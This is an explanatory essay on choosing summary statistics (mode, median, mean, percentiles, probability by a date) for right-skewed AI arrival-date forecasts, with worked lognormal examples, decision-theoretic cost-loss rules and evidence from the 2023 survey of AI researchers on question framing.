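# Choosing summary statistics for skewed AI timeline distributions

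## What a skewed arrival-date distribution is and how it is summarised

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. Often the milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches capable people across nearly all intellectual work, but it can be narrower, such as an AI that could take over a software company's programming. Because nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates, with some chance for 2028, some for 2035 and some for 2060. The result is an arrival-date distribution. People usually cite only one year or one percentage from it in conversation, headlines and policy papers, so few ever see the whole distribution.

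Suppose a forecaster tells one audience that AGI will most likely come around 2030, another that her date is 2035, and a third that she sees a 16% chance of AGI before 2030. The audiences would leave with quite different ideas of how urgent the matter is, yet all three statements may truthfully describe the same belief. This can happen because her distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of late dates and no matching tail of early ones, so its peak, halfway point and average fall in different years.

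### Two ways to draw the same forecast

A density curve shows how concentrated the probability is around each date, and the area under it between two dates is the chance that the milestone arrives between them. A cumulative curve rises from 0% towards 100%, and its height at any date is the chance that the milestone has arrived by then. The two curves contain the same information, since the cumulative curve's height at a date equals the area under the density curve up to that date. The density curve peaks where the cumulative curve is steepest, which may be at a date when the chance of the milestone having arrived is still low.

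People have trouble moving between them. Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people*, tested nine pictorial displays on well-educated people with little or no technical training. Different displays worked best for different questions, and a cumulative curve on its own badly misled some people about the mean. A rusty knowledge of statistics did not help. Pending further experiments, they recommended plotting the cumulative curve directly above the density curve, on the same horizontal scale, with the mean marked on both.

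The forecaster's numbers above come from an invented forecast, the example distribution. It begins at the start of 2027 and is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. The median wait is 8 years, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1. The chance of arrival within t years of the start of 2027 is then

F(t) = Φ(ln(t/8)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given value. For arrival before 2030, t is 3, ln(3/8) is about −0.98, and Φ(−0.98) is about 0.16. One standard deviation here is a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, so roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 2.9 and 21.7 years out, from December 2029 to the autumn of 2048. Taken year by year, the chance is about 2% for 2027, 6% for 2028 and 8% for each of 2029 and 2030. After that it declines slowly,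 to just under 5% for 2035 and 1.5% for 2045.

### Why arrival dates skew late

The most obvious reason arrival-date distributions are skewed toward later dates is that a milestone that hasn't happened yet can't arrive in the past. If a forecast made at the start of 2027 expects a milestone at the start of 2035, the milestone can come at most eight years early, but it can easily come thirty years late.

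Skew also appears without delays. Suppose the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The first year then has 10% of the probability, the second has 9% (a tenth of the remaining 90%), the third has 8.1%, and so on. The first year is the most likely, but the total probability passes 50% only in the seventh year, and the average arrival is in the tenth. Later years have less probability because the milestone may already have arrived, not because progress has slowed.

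Skew can also arise because delays tend to multiply. A bottleneck that halves the speed of research turns an 8-year job into a 16-year one, while a breakthrough that doubles the speed turns it into a 4-year one. Three such bottlenecks give 64 years and three such breakthroughs give 1 year, so balanced uncertainty about speed produces a distribution skewed towards later dates. The documentation for the statistics program JMP describes the lognormal distribution as a product of many small positive factors and notes that analysts commonly use it for failure times. Whether AI research resembles such a product is a matter of judgement, but the arithmetic applies to any forecaster who thinks in terms of "twice as fast or twice as slow".

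Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), gave a reason for the skew that is specific to AI. He called AGI timelines "very lognormal" because the past decade's progress had come from increasing training compute more than fourfold a year, and he thought that chips, electricity and the share of GDP spent on training could not sustain this beyond 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where he expected the easy gains to run out. This claim is stronger than the one in the 10% example, because Patel expects the yearly chance itself to fall. His late tail depends on a forecast about chips and power that could prove wrong, but much of the skew would remain even then, for the simpler reasons.

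Published forecasts tend to have this shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares several and finds that they have much the same shape but different widths. One, by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord's own forecast, for AI transformative enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress, has a median of 2038 and a 10% chance that arrival takes more than a century.

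The choice of distribution family is less settled. In the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family*, one contributor thought the lognormal "a good first guess" but its tails too small at both ends. Suggested alternatives included the heavier-tailed log-logistic distribution and a mixture of several lognormals. The objection has some merit, since the example distribution puts just over 1% of its probability after 2100, far too little for someone with Ord's view. The example is meant to make the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate.

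### Mode, median, mean and percentiles

The usual summaries of the example distribution run from 2029 to 2055:

| Summary | Meaning | Example distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single most likely date, where the density peaks | December 2029 |
| Modal year | The calendar year with the most probability | 2029 and 2030, practically tied at about 8% each |
| Median | The date by which arrival has a 50% chance | Start of 2035 |
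| Mean | The average of all possible dates, weighted by probability | Early 2040 |
| 10th percentile | The date by which arrival has a 10% chance | Early 2029 |
| 90th percentile | The date by which arrival has a 90% chance | Late 2055 |
| Probability by a date | The total chance of arrival before a stated date | 16% before 2030 |

The curve that gives the probability of arrival by each date also gives the percentiles. A percentile is the date at which that probability reaches a given level, such as 50% for the median. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and here it covers almost 27 years.

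Statistics alone does not determine which of these summaries is best. For 10,000 random numbers from a lognormal distribution, the online statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, reports a mean of 1.677, a median of 0.989 and a mode of 0.680, and says there is no obvious answer to which is more meaningful. For a forecast that someone will act on, the answer depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

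The mode is the easiest summary to picture and probably the easiest to misread, because the most likely year need not be likely. In the example, the modal year has a probability of 8%, and the chance that the milestone arrives by the peak of the density is only 16%. The mode also depends on the length of the periods the forecaster uses. By calendar year, 2029 and 2030 tie. By decade, the mode is the 2030s, with 52%, although the density peaks before 2030. Grouping also roughly doubled the mode given for the NIST sample, which is the midpoint of the tallest bar in a histogram. A lognormal with the same mean and median peaks at about 0.35.

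The mode can move earlier just because the forecaster has become less sure. For a lognormal wait with median m and log standard deviation σ, the density peaks at m × e^(−σ²) and the mean is m × e^(σ²/2). If the median stays at the start of 2035, a σ of 0.5 puts the peak in early 2033 and the mean in early 2036, while a σ of 1.5 puts the peak in late 2027 and the mean in mid-2051. The chance of arrival before 2030 is about 2% when σ is 0.5 and 26% when it is 1.5. An early modal year may therefore reflect wide uncertainty more than any specific reason to expect AGI soon, though wide uncertainty also raises the chance of early arrival.

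The mean has the opposite weakness because the late tail pulls it later. In the example, the milestone has a 69% chance of arriving before the mean date. The median is steadier because it depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it. It stays at the same date if someone redraws the forecast on a logarithmic time axis, but the peak moves. On that axis, the example distribution is a symmetrical bell that peaks at 2035.

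Forecasts from a computer model involve another number that is easily mistaken for the median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, distinguishes the median arrival date from the "arrival date with median parameters", which is the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. The project warns that the two sometimes differ significantly. For example, suppose a milestone needs two independent stages, one after the other, and the length of each is lognormally distributed with a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 1. Setting both stages to their medians gives 8 years, but the median of the total is nearly 10, because a stage that overruns can add far more time than a quick one can save.

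Some disagreements about timelines may be partly disagreements about which number to mention. Ord points out that people worried about AI stress that transformation could come within a few years, while more conservative voices stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely than just a few, and that both statements are true of his own forecast. Both are also true of the example distribution, which gives a 16% chance of a wait under 3 years and a 23% chance of a wait between 10 and 20 years. He would rather people didn't summarise distributions this wide with a single number. He objects to "4 years" as a summary of Kokotajlo's forecast because almost everyone would hear it as something like "between 3 and 5 years".

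### What "by 2030" means

A probability of arrival by a date can be misunderstood if the deadline is unclear. "By 2030" could mean before 1 January 2030 or by the end of that year. Under the example distribution, the chance of arrival is 16% by the first deadline and 24% by the second.

Forecasters sometimes misunderstand whether "by 2027" includes 2027 itself. In October 2025, a trader on the prediction-market site Manifold asked about this in the market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, which used a definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. The trader wanted to know whether the answer for "2027" would be no if a company released AGI on 1 July 2027. The market's creator said it would, because "by" meant "before". Anyone who had taken "by 2027" to include 2027 had been trading on a deadline a year too late.

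The forecasting platform Metaculus uses "before January 1, 2030" as its model wording for a deadline. Under its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, authors should write every date in that full form. Deadlines are in Coordinated Universal Time unless the question's author chooses another time zone.

A median given only as a year has a smaller version of the same fault. When the AI Futures Project compiled its members' past forecasts, it often had no record of which part of a year they had meant, so it read "2030" as the middle of 2030. This convention is reasonable, but if the example distribution's median, the very start of 2035, were reported as "2035", it would be read as six months too late.

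### When the milestone may never arrive

The example distribution assumes that the milestone eventually arrives, which many forecasters would not accept. A catastrophe could end AI research first, governments could agree on a lasting ban, or the milestone could be impossible to reach. Suppose the forecaster now assigns a 20% probability that the milestone never arrives, and spreads the other 80% over dates in the same proportions as before.

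A 20% chance that AGI never arrives cuts the probability of arrival by any given date by a fifth. The chance of arrival before 2030 falls from 16% to 13%, and the chance by the end of 2030 falls from 24% to about 20%. The median moves to about the start of 2038, when the original distribution reached 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Later percentiles move much further. The 75th goes from autumn 2042 to early 2064, and there is no longer a 90th because the total probability never exceeds 80%. There is no finite mean either, because a 20% chance of never arriving makes the average wait infinite. The density peak stays in December 2029, so someone who reports only the most likely date would give the same date whether they were certain AGI would arrive or thought there was a 20% chance it never would.

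The effect on the summary statistics depends on which dates the 20% comes from. If the forecaster had taken all of it from her latest dates, those after the middle of 2045, the chance before 2030 would still be 16% and the median would still be the start of 2035. She would lose only the far percentiles and the mean. This is an extreme case of NIST's general point about heavy tails, that extreme values distort the mean but not the median, because the median depends on rank.

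In practice, "never" often means "not within the period the question covers". A date question on Metaculus can have an open upper bound, which lets forecasters put probability beyond the last date on the scale. One such question, on the first flight of a SpaceX booster, resolved as later than 29 March 2022. If a forecaster puts 20% after the end of a question that runs to 2100, nobody can tell from that figure whether she expects a late arrival or none.

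### Conditional forecasts and fair comparison

The forecaster can restore the missing mean by excluding the "never" cases. If AGI arrives at all, her median is 2035 and her mean is early 2040. This is a conditional forecast because it assumes that AGI arrives, and here it is the same as the original example distribution. Her median is 2038 when the "never" cases are included. Both medians are accurate, but people who repeat the 2035 figure can easily leave out the condition.

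Other conditions work the same way. Suppose the example distribution is conditional on no government slowing AI development. If the forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely and would double every waiting time, her unconditional chance of arrival before 2030 is about 13%, and her unconditional median is late 2036. Someone told only the conditional median of 2035 cannot work out these figures, because they also depend on how likely she thinks a slowdown is and how much she thinks it would delay arrival.

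Metaculus makes such assumptions explicit by asking for conditional forecasts in pairs, one probability if another event happens and one if it does not. Once the outcome of that event is known, Metaculus annuls the forecast that assumed the opposite without scoring it, because a conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition is met.

The output of a timelines model is also, in effect, conditional on the model being right. The AI Futures Project publishes its model's output separately from its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust for what they think the model gets wrong. In January 2026, one member, Eli Lifland, gave a median for a fully automated programmer that was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AI at the level of top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks was about a year and a half earlier than the model's.

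The choice of milestone can move the date as much as any of this. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the expert-level AI was December 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts his median for an "Automated Coder" at about the same time at late 2029. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The two medians differ by about a year because the milestones differ. Two forecasts are comparable only when the milestone, the condition and the statistic all match, and a year in a headline is seldom accompanied by any of them.

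## Which summary the theory of decisions recommends

Two people who agree on a milestone and a condition still have to choose a statistic. In decision theory, a planner specifies how bad each possible error would be, which statisticians call a loss function, and then picks the date with the lowest expected loss. Two people with the same forecast but different loss functions should therefore plan around different dates.

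### The best date depends on the cost of errors

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, works out which loss functions lead to which summaries. The median is the easiest to derive. Suppose every year of error is equally bad, whether the reported date is too early or too late. Moving the reported date a day later adds a day of error if AGI has already arrived by then and removes a day if it hasn't. The move therefore reduces the expected error as long as AGI is more likely to arrive after the new date than before it. The expected error is smallest at the date where AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after, which is the median.

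If the loss grows with the square of the error, a 20-year miss counts four times as much as a 10-year miss. The best date is then the mean, which is pulled towards the late tail because the biggest misses come from there. Under all-or-nothing loss, a forecast earns full credit if it falls within some tolerance of the truth and none otherwise. The best date is then the one with the most probability within that tolerance on either side, and it approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks.

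For the example distribution, six loss functions give best dates almost twenty years apart:

| What an error costs | Best summary | Example distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing within a year either way, otherwise a fixed amount | Middle of the most probable two-year window | February 2030 |
| The same for every year of error | Median | Start of 2035 |
| The square of the error | Mean | Early 2040 |
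| Nine times as much per year if AGI comes before the reported date as if it comes after | 10th percentile | Early 2029 |
| The error as a share of the actual wait | Median, after giving short waits extra weight | December 2029 |
| The error as a share of the forecast wait | Median, after giving long waits extra weight | Autumn 2048 |

The last two rows are both variations on percentage error, but their recommended summaries are 19 years apart. A five-year miss is 250% of the actual wait if AGI arrives after two years but only 25% if it arrives after twenty, so a forecaster scored on error as a percentage of the actual wait has reason to forecast an earlier date. Gneiting collects three surveys of businesses and other organisations from 1995 to 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used this measure. He warns that it tends to favour forecasts that are far too low.

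Choosing the wrong summary increases the average error only modestly in this case. The median misses by 9.0 years on average, the mean by 10.1 and the date of the density peak by 10.6. The forecast is so wide that any single date has a large average error.

A mismatch between the forecast and the scoring can also make a poor forecaster look good. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist won on error relative to the forecast. The statistician lost on those two measures only because the mean was the wrong summary to report for them. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported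 the right summary for each measure beat or equalled all three.

Forecasters who are asked only "When do you expect AGI?" haven't been told what would count as a good answer. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people asked for a "best prediction" may report a mean, a mode, a median or some other percentile. He recommends telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored or naming the statistic they should report.

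### Why the mode is fragile

All-or-nothing loss suits an office sweepstake on the year of AGI but few plans, because it treats a safeguard that is two years late as no better than one that is thirty years late. Even where it applies, the best date depends heavily on the tolerance. In the example, the best date is February 2030 with a tolerance of one year on either side, October 2032 with five years, and June 2037 with ten. This is also why the most likely period shifts, as described earlier, when we count by decade instead of by single year.

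The most likely date also depends on how time is measured. Gneiting cites a proposal from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live, to count a prediction as accurate if it is within a factor of two. A prediction of two months would be right if the patient died after one to four months. Under that rule, the best forecast in the example is 8 years, because the range from 4 to 16 years holds 51% of the probability. A forecast of about 3 years, at the density peak, would be right only a third of the time. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore name most likely dates five years apart if one thinks in calendar years and the other in multiples.

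The mode can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the forecaster learns of a huge computing project due in 2033, and moves 2.5 percentage points of probability to that year from dates after 2055. This makes her forecast earlier, and her median moves from the start of 2035 to the middle of 2034. But 2033 now has 8.5%, more than any other year, so her modal year moves from 2029 or 2030 to 2033, and anyone following only the mode would think she had become less worried.

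A deeper problem with the mode is that scoring rules cannot, in general, reward forecasters for reporting it honestly. A scoring rule elicits a statistic if reporting its true value is the only way to get the best expected score. Absolute error elicits the median. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no rule can in general elicit the mode of a continuous distribution, a question Gneiting had left open in 2009. In *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) extended the proof to distributions with a continuous density and a single peak.

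Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler start from two forecasts that are almost flat over the same years, one with a barely visible peak in 2030 and the other with one in 2034. The modes are four years apart, but the probabilities hardly differ, so any given report has nearly the same expected score under both forecasts. By shrinking the peaks further, they show that a scoring rule that rewarded the correct mode in every such case would have to give all reports the same score, so it could not reward the correct mode at all.

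Some statistics that no scoring rule elicits can still be calculated from others that scoring rules do elicit. The variance, for example, can be calculated from the mean and the mean of the squares. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) prove in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that the mode cannot be calculated this way, at least from any finite list of the usual kind of statistics, such as means and percentiles. They also describe a simulation by Heinrich that shows how hard the mode can be to estimate in practice. He drew samples from a distribution with two peaks of different heights and estimated the mode from the narrow window that held the most data. The estimate was nearer the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials, however narrow the window.

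These theorems cover very broad classes of distributions, but a mode can still be elicited in two cases. If everyone accepts that a forecast is lognormal, two percentiles determine the mode. A prize for naming the right calendar year also elicits the modal year, as the zero-one score does for any list of separate outcomes. Neither case helps much when someone says AGI will "most likely" come around some date without specifying a distribution or a period.

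### When to be ready

Many plans have a completion date, and the loss from finishing late differs from the loss from finishing early. Suppose a company wants safeguards in place when AGI arrives. Each year late causes a loss of L, and each year early causes a loss of E from upkeep, tied-up money, and building around systems that will be out of date.

Let F(x) be the probability that AGI has arrived by date x. If the company postpones completion from x by a short time, it pays for more lateness with probability F(x) and saves on earliness with probability 1 − F(x). Postponing stops being worthwhile when the two balance:

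F(x) × L = (1 − F(x)) × E, so F(x) = E/(E + L).

The company should have its safeguards ready by that percentile, which is the median if lateness and earliness are equally harmful. If lateness is three times as harmful, it is the 25th percentile, which in the example falls in January 2031. If L is 9E, the ratio is 1/10, so the safeguards should be ready by the 10th percentile, early 2029. If L is 99E, they should be ready by the 1st percentile, October 2027.

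The choice of summary makes a large difference to the expected loss. If L is 9E, the expected loss in units of E is 11.7 for being ready at the 10th percentile, 24.3 at the median, and 50.5 at the mean. The modal date does well here, at 11.9, but only because it lies at the 16th percentile of this distribution. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, it would lie at the 31st.

The rule still holds if AGI might never come. Adding a 20% probability that it never does moves the 10th percentile only from March to July 2029, while the median moves by three years. The rule is more sensitive to the assumption that costs rise by the same amount with each year of error. If both costs grew with the square of the error, still weighted nine to one, the best date would be in autumn 2032, because the rare cases in which the company is ready decades too soon would become very expensive. If safeguards cost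 little to keep running once built, the best date would instead move earlier. A planner therefore has to consider how the costs grow, as well as which kind of error is worse.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Other decisions are simply yes or no. A precaution costs C whether or not AGI arrives, and averts a loss of B if AGI arrives by the date that matters. If the probability of arrival by then is p, the precaution saves p × B on average. It is worth taking when

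p > C/B.

Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting model, traces the underlying cost-loss model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies the same threshold to protecting roads from ice.

If a precaution costs $10 million and would avert a $100 million loss if AGI came before 2030, the action threshold is 10%. The example distribution gives a 16% chance, so the expected saving is about $16 million and the precaution is worth buying. Rejecting it because AGI "probably won't come before 2030" would in effect mean using a threshold of 50%, which would be right only if the precaution cost $50 million.

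A percentile can serve the same purpose. The chance of arrival before 2030 exceeds 10% exactly when the 10th percentile falls before 2030, as it does here. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the equivalent rule for rain. A user for whom acting costs 10% of the potential loss can act if the 90th percentile of forecast rainfall is above zero. The relevant percentile is high for rain and low for AGI because the danger lies in large amounts of rain and early arrival dates.

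Few precautions avert the whole loss. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives a threshold for this case:

p > C/(L + C − M),

where L is now the total loss without the precaution and M is the total loss with it, including its cost, if the event happens. If the $10 million precaution prevents only half of the $100 million loss, M is $60 million and the threshold doubles to 20%. The 16% chance no longer justifies it. This is still C/B, with B as the loss that the precaution actually prevents.

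The same formula connects the threshold rule to the readiness rule. Readiness in any one year can be treated as a separate precaution that wastes E if AGI has not arrived and prevents a loss of L if it has. Setting C to E and M to zero gives a threshold of E/(E + L), and the date to be ready is the first date at which the probability that AGI has arrived reaches that threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, prove a general version of this connection, showing that every loss function for which a given percentile is the best forecast is a weighted combination of yes-or-no bets, one for each possible cut-off.

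All of this assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A road authority can check its forecasts against past winters, but there are no past AGI arrivals to check a timeline forecast against. If a precaution is justified only above a probability of 15% and the forecast gives 16%, a small error could reverse the decision. If the threshold is 1%, the precaution would still be justified even if the forecast were much too high.

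### Lead time and useful life

The threshold rule needs a date, and round numbers such as 2030 are often the wrong one. A measure takes effect only after its lead time and may stop being useful some years later. If the decision comes at the start of 2027, the lead time is a years and the useful life is u years, the probability that matters is

F(a + u) − F(a),

the chance that AGI arrives while the measure works.

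A measure with a three-year lead time begins to work at the start of 2030, so the 16% chance of arrival before 2030 is the chance that the measure comes too late, not a reason to adopt it. If the measure is useful for one year, it covers 8% of the probability and fails a 10% threshold. If it is useful for two years, it covers 16% and passes, and if it is useful for ten, it covers 52%.

For a measure that will stay useful for decades, the practical choice is often between starting now and starting next year. Waiting a year leaves only 2030 uncovered, so the planner should compare 8% of the averted loss with what the delay would save, such as a year of upkeep and interest.

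A long lead time reduces a project's value without ruling the project out. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. A new book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Under the example distribution, the chance that AI arrives within five years is 32%, so the book would keep 68%. Whether it is still worth writing depends on what else its author could do with the time. Ord adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it.

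### What a median or a cut-off date leaves out

A median alone is not enough to make any of these decisions unless the cost ratio is one half. The forecasts below are all lognormal, with time measured from the start of 2027. The first three have the same median, and the second, fourth and fifth have the same chance of arrival before 2030.

| Median | Log standard deviation | Before 2030 | Before 2032 | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
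|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2035 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 17% | 2031 | 2042 |
| Start of 2035 | 1 | 16% | 32% | 2029 | 2055 |
| Start of 2035 | 1.5 | 26% | 38% | 2028 | 2081 |
| Late 2031 | 0.5 | 16% | 52% | 2029 | 2036 |
| Early 2040 | 1.5 | 16% | 26% | 2028 | 2116 |

Three people who all say "2035" may therefore need different plans. If a precaution is worth taking once the chance of arrival before 2030 reaches 10%, the person with the narrowest forecast should skip it and the other two should take it. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, they should aim to be ready in 2031, 2029 and 2028, going from the narrowest forecast to the widest.

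A probability by a fixed date, by contrast, leaves out how the remaining probability is spread after that date. Three people who say "16% before 2030" can have medians near 2032, 2035 and 2040. They agree about a precaution that matters only before 2030, but should disagree about a ten-year research programme, since one of them is 90% sure that AGI will have arrived by 2036 and another reaches 90% only by 2116. The probability is also sensitive to the choice of cut-off. Moving the cut-off from the start of 2030 to the start of 2032 doubles the probability in the example, from 16% to 32%, so a planner with a threshold of 25% would change her mind if the question used the later date.

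People disagree about how much small differences in the median matter. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (Campos and Ace, 2022) recommended different strategies for people with different timelines. In a December 2022 response, the commenter alexrjl suggested that a two-year shift in someone's median looks like a shift of only a few percentage points in the chance of AGI by any given year. He thought it was usually more helpful to ask which strategies would turn out to have been useful if AGI arrived in, say, 2030.

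The example distribution partly supports him. Moving its median from 8 years to 10 lowers the chance before 2030 from 16% to 11%, which is still above a 10% threshold. But that removes nearly a third of the early risk, and the largest change at any date, around the end of 2035, is 9 percentage points, which is more than a few. The claim also depends on the forecast being wide and the median being far enough away. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, the same shift changes the probability by up to 18 points. With the original spread, moving the median from 3 years to 5 lowers the chance before 2030 from 50% to 30%.

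Siméon Campos replied that optimising over a whole distribution takes too much effort for individuals and many organisations, and that they do better to pick a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem. This is a fair point about how people work. The readiness rule accommodates it by requiring only one judgement, about how bad it is to be late compared with early, and giving a single year, which will usually differ from the median.

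### When the most likely date passes

A forecaster who names a most likely date for AGI will probably see that date pass without it. In the example, the forecast peaks in December 2029, and there is an 84% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. Ord worries that when a named year passes without AGI, people will dismiss those who named it. If the forecast was skewed, that would usually be a mistake.

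Non-arrival by the peak rules out the 16% of the distribution before it. The new median divides the remaining 84% in half, so it lies where the old distribution reached 58%, in October 2036. The median is less than two years later than before, although three years have passed. If the forecaster had also given a 20% chance to AGI never arriving, that chance would rise only to 23%.

A missed mode also does little to separate rival forecasts. Compare the example with the narrower forecast that has the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The narrower forecast gave a 98% chance of no arrival by December 2029, against 84% for the example. If that date passed without arrival, someone who had thought the two equally credible would favour the narrower by 54% to 46%. News about what AI systems had learned to do in those three years would normally matter far more. A date would have to be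 much later, such as the 90th percentile in late 2055, for its passing to count heavily against the example distribution.

If a forecaster had given a 90% chance of AGI before 2030, however, its absence at the end of 2029 would be a serious forecasting failure, whatever date she had called most likely. She should be judged on the probability she gave to arrival by then, so a modal date should be accompanied by the probability of arrival by that date.

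### Choices that need the whole distribution

Someone publishing a forecast usually cannot know which decisions readers will use it for. The cost-loss model in *GenCast* covers users who act on a small probability of severe weather and those who wait until it is nearly certain, and measures the forecast's value separately for each cost ratio. Readers of an AGI forecast have thresholds for acting that vary at least as much. Several percentiles, or a full cumulative curve, would let each reader apply their own threshold. Even a single decision-maker needs the full curve for some decisions.

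**Dividing a budget.** Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among work for different periods in which AGI might arrive, and each doubling of the money for a period brings the same additional benefit if AGI arrives then. Under the best split, the last dollar spent on each period has the same expected benefit, which here means spending in proportion to each period's probability. In the example, this gives $16 million for arrival before 2030, $34 million for 2030 to 2034, $29 million for 2035 to 2044 and $21 million for later dates. Spending everything on one period would be best only if returns did not diminish.

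Ord makes a similar point with Kokotajlo's forecast, which gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% for all later terms. Planning only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

**Weighting by impact.** Action may achieve more if AGI arrives at some dates than at others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, calls the expected impact of a strategy in a given timeline scenario its "leverage". The weight for each period is then

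probability of arrival in the period × leverage if AGI arrives then.

If the funder's money would achieve three times as much with arrival before 2030, that period's share rises from $16 million to $37 million, and the other shares fall to $25 million, $22 million and $16 million.

The note calculates the leverage of work against an AI takeover as the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one. For work to improve that future, leverage is the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. Forethought estimates that a future without takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2035 than if it does by the end of 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would then be worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Such estimates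 are much more speculative than most timeline forecasts, but they can change the budget just as much.

Weighting also changes the best single date. Gneiting proves that if the penalty for an error is multiplied by a weight that depends on when the event happens, the best forecast is the summary that would be best without the weights, but taken from a reweighted distribution. In that distribution, each date's probability is multiplied by its weight and the total is rescaled to 100%. If errors matter three times as much when AGI arrives before 2030, the reweighted median is in spring 2032. That may be a sensible date to plan around, but a forecaster who presented it as her median would mislead people, since she still gives AGI an even chance of arriving after the start of 2035.

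A planner can sometimes wait for the forecast to improve. The precaution discussed earlier costs $10 million and averts a $100 million loss if AGI arrives before 2030. With perfect foresight, the planner would buy it only in the 16% of cases where she needed it, at an average cost of $1.6 million. Better timeline research is therefore worth at most $8.4 million for this decision, the difference between that average and the $10 million cost of buying now. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* uses the same comparison to value its forecasts. The maximum is highest for decisions whose threshold is close to the current probability and falls towards zero for those that are already clear.

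Real information is imperfect and takes time to arrive. Suppose that by the start of 2028, if AGI has not arrived, new evidence will have moved the chance of arrival before 2030 to either 26% or 3.5%, with equal probability. If the precaution works immediately, waiting has a lower expected cost than buying now, at about $8.5 million including the 2% risk that AGI arrives in 2027. If the precaution takes a year to set up, a planner who waits until 2028 is also unprotected that year. Assuming the evidence changes the risks for 2028 and 2029 by the same proportion, the expected cost of waiting rises to about $14 million, compared with $12 million for ordering the precaution now.

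The calculation depends on how much the planner can expect to learn. Ord thinks that uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to resolve until the events are imminent, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. If he is right, the planner gains little by delaying any measure with a long lead time.

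## Experiments on asking for a year or for a probability

A fixed-probability question asks a forecaster for the year by which the milestone has, say, a 50% chance of having arrived. A fixed-year question asks for the chance that it arrives within, say, 20 years. If she answers both from the same distribution, her answers should be consistent. In the example distribution, 50% corresponds to the start of 2035, whichever of the two the question supplies. But when researchers put the two questions to comparable groups of people, the answers did not fit a single distribution.

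### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The largest test is part of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey ran in October 2023, and 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues responded. Half of them, chosen at random, answered fixed-probability questions and the other half answered fixed-year questions, and each person kept the same format throughout.

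One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. One group (875 usable answers) said how many years it would take for the chance of arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other (837) gave the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. Separate questions were about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

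Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers as people had typed them. The medians were:

| Milestone | Asked for years until 10%, 50% and 90% | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% within 10, 20 and 40 years |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% within 10, 20 and 50 years |

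These medians are directly comparable. If half of a group thinks the chance reaches 50% within 20 years, half of that group should answer "50% or more" when asked about 20 years. So if both groups had held the same beliefs, the group asked for probabilities would have given a median of 50% for 20 years. Its median was 30%, and it reached 50% only at 40 years. It reached 10% at 10 years, compared with 5 years for the other group.

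With more than 800 people in each group, chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain a gap this large. A company that wanted safeguards ready by the 10th percentile would have aimed for 2028 on one set of answers and 2033 on the other. A funder who would act only if the chance of arrival within 20 years was at least 40% would have acted on the first set but not the second.

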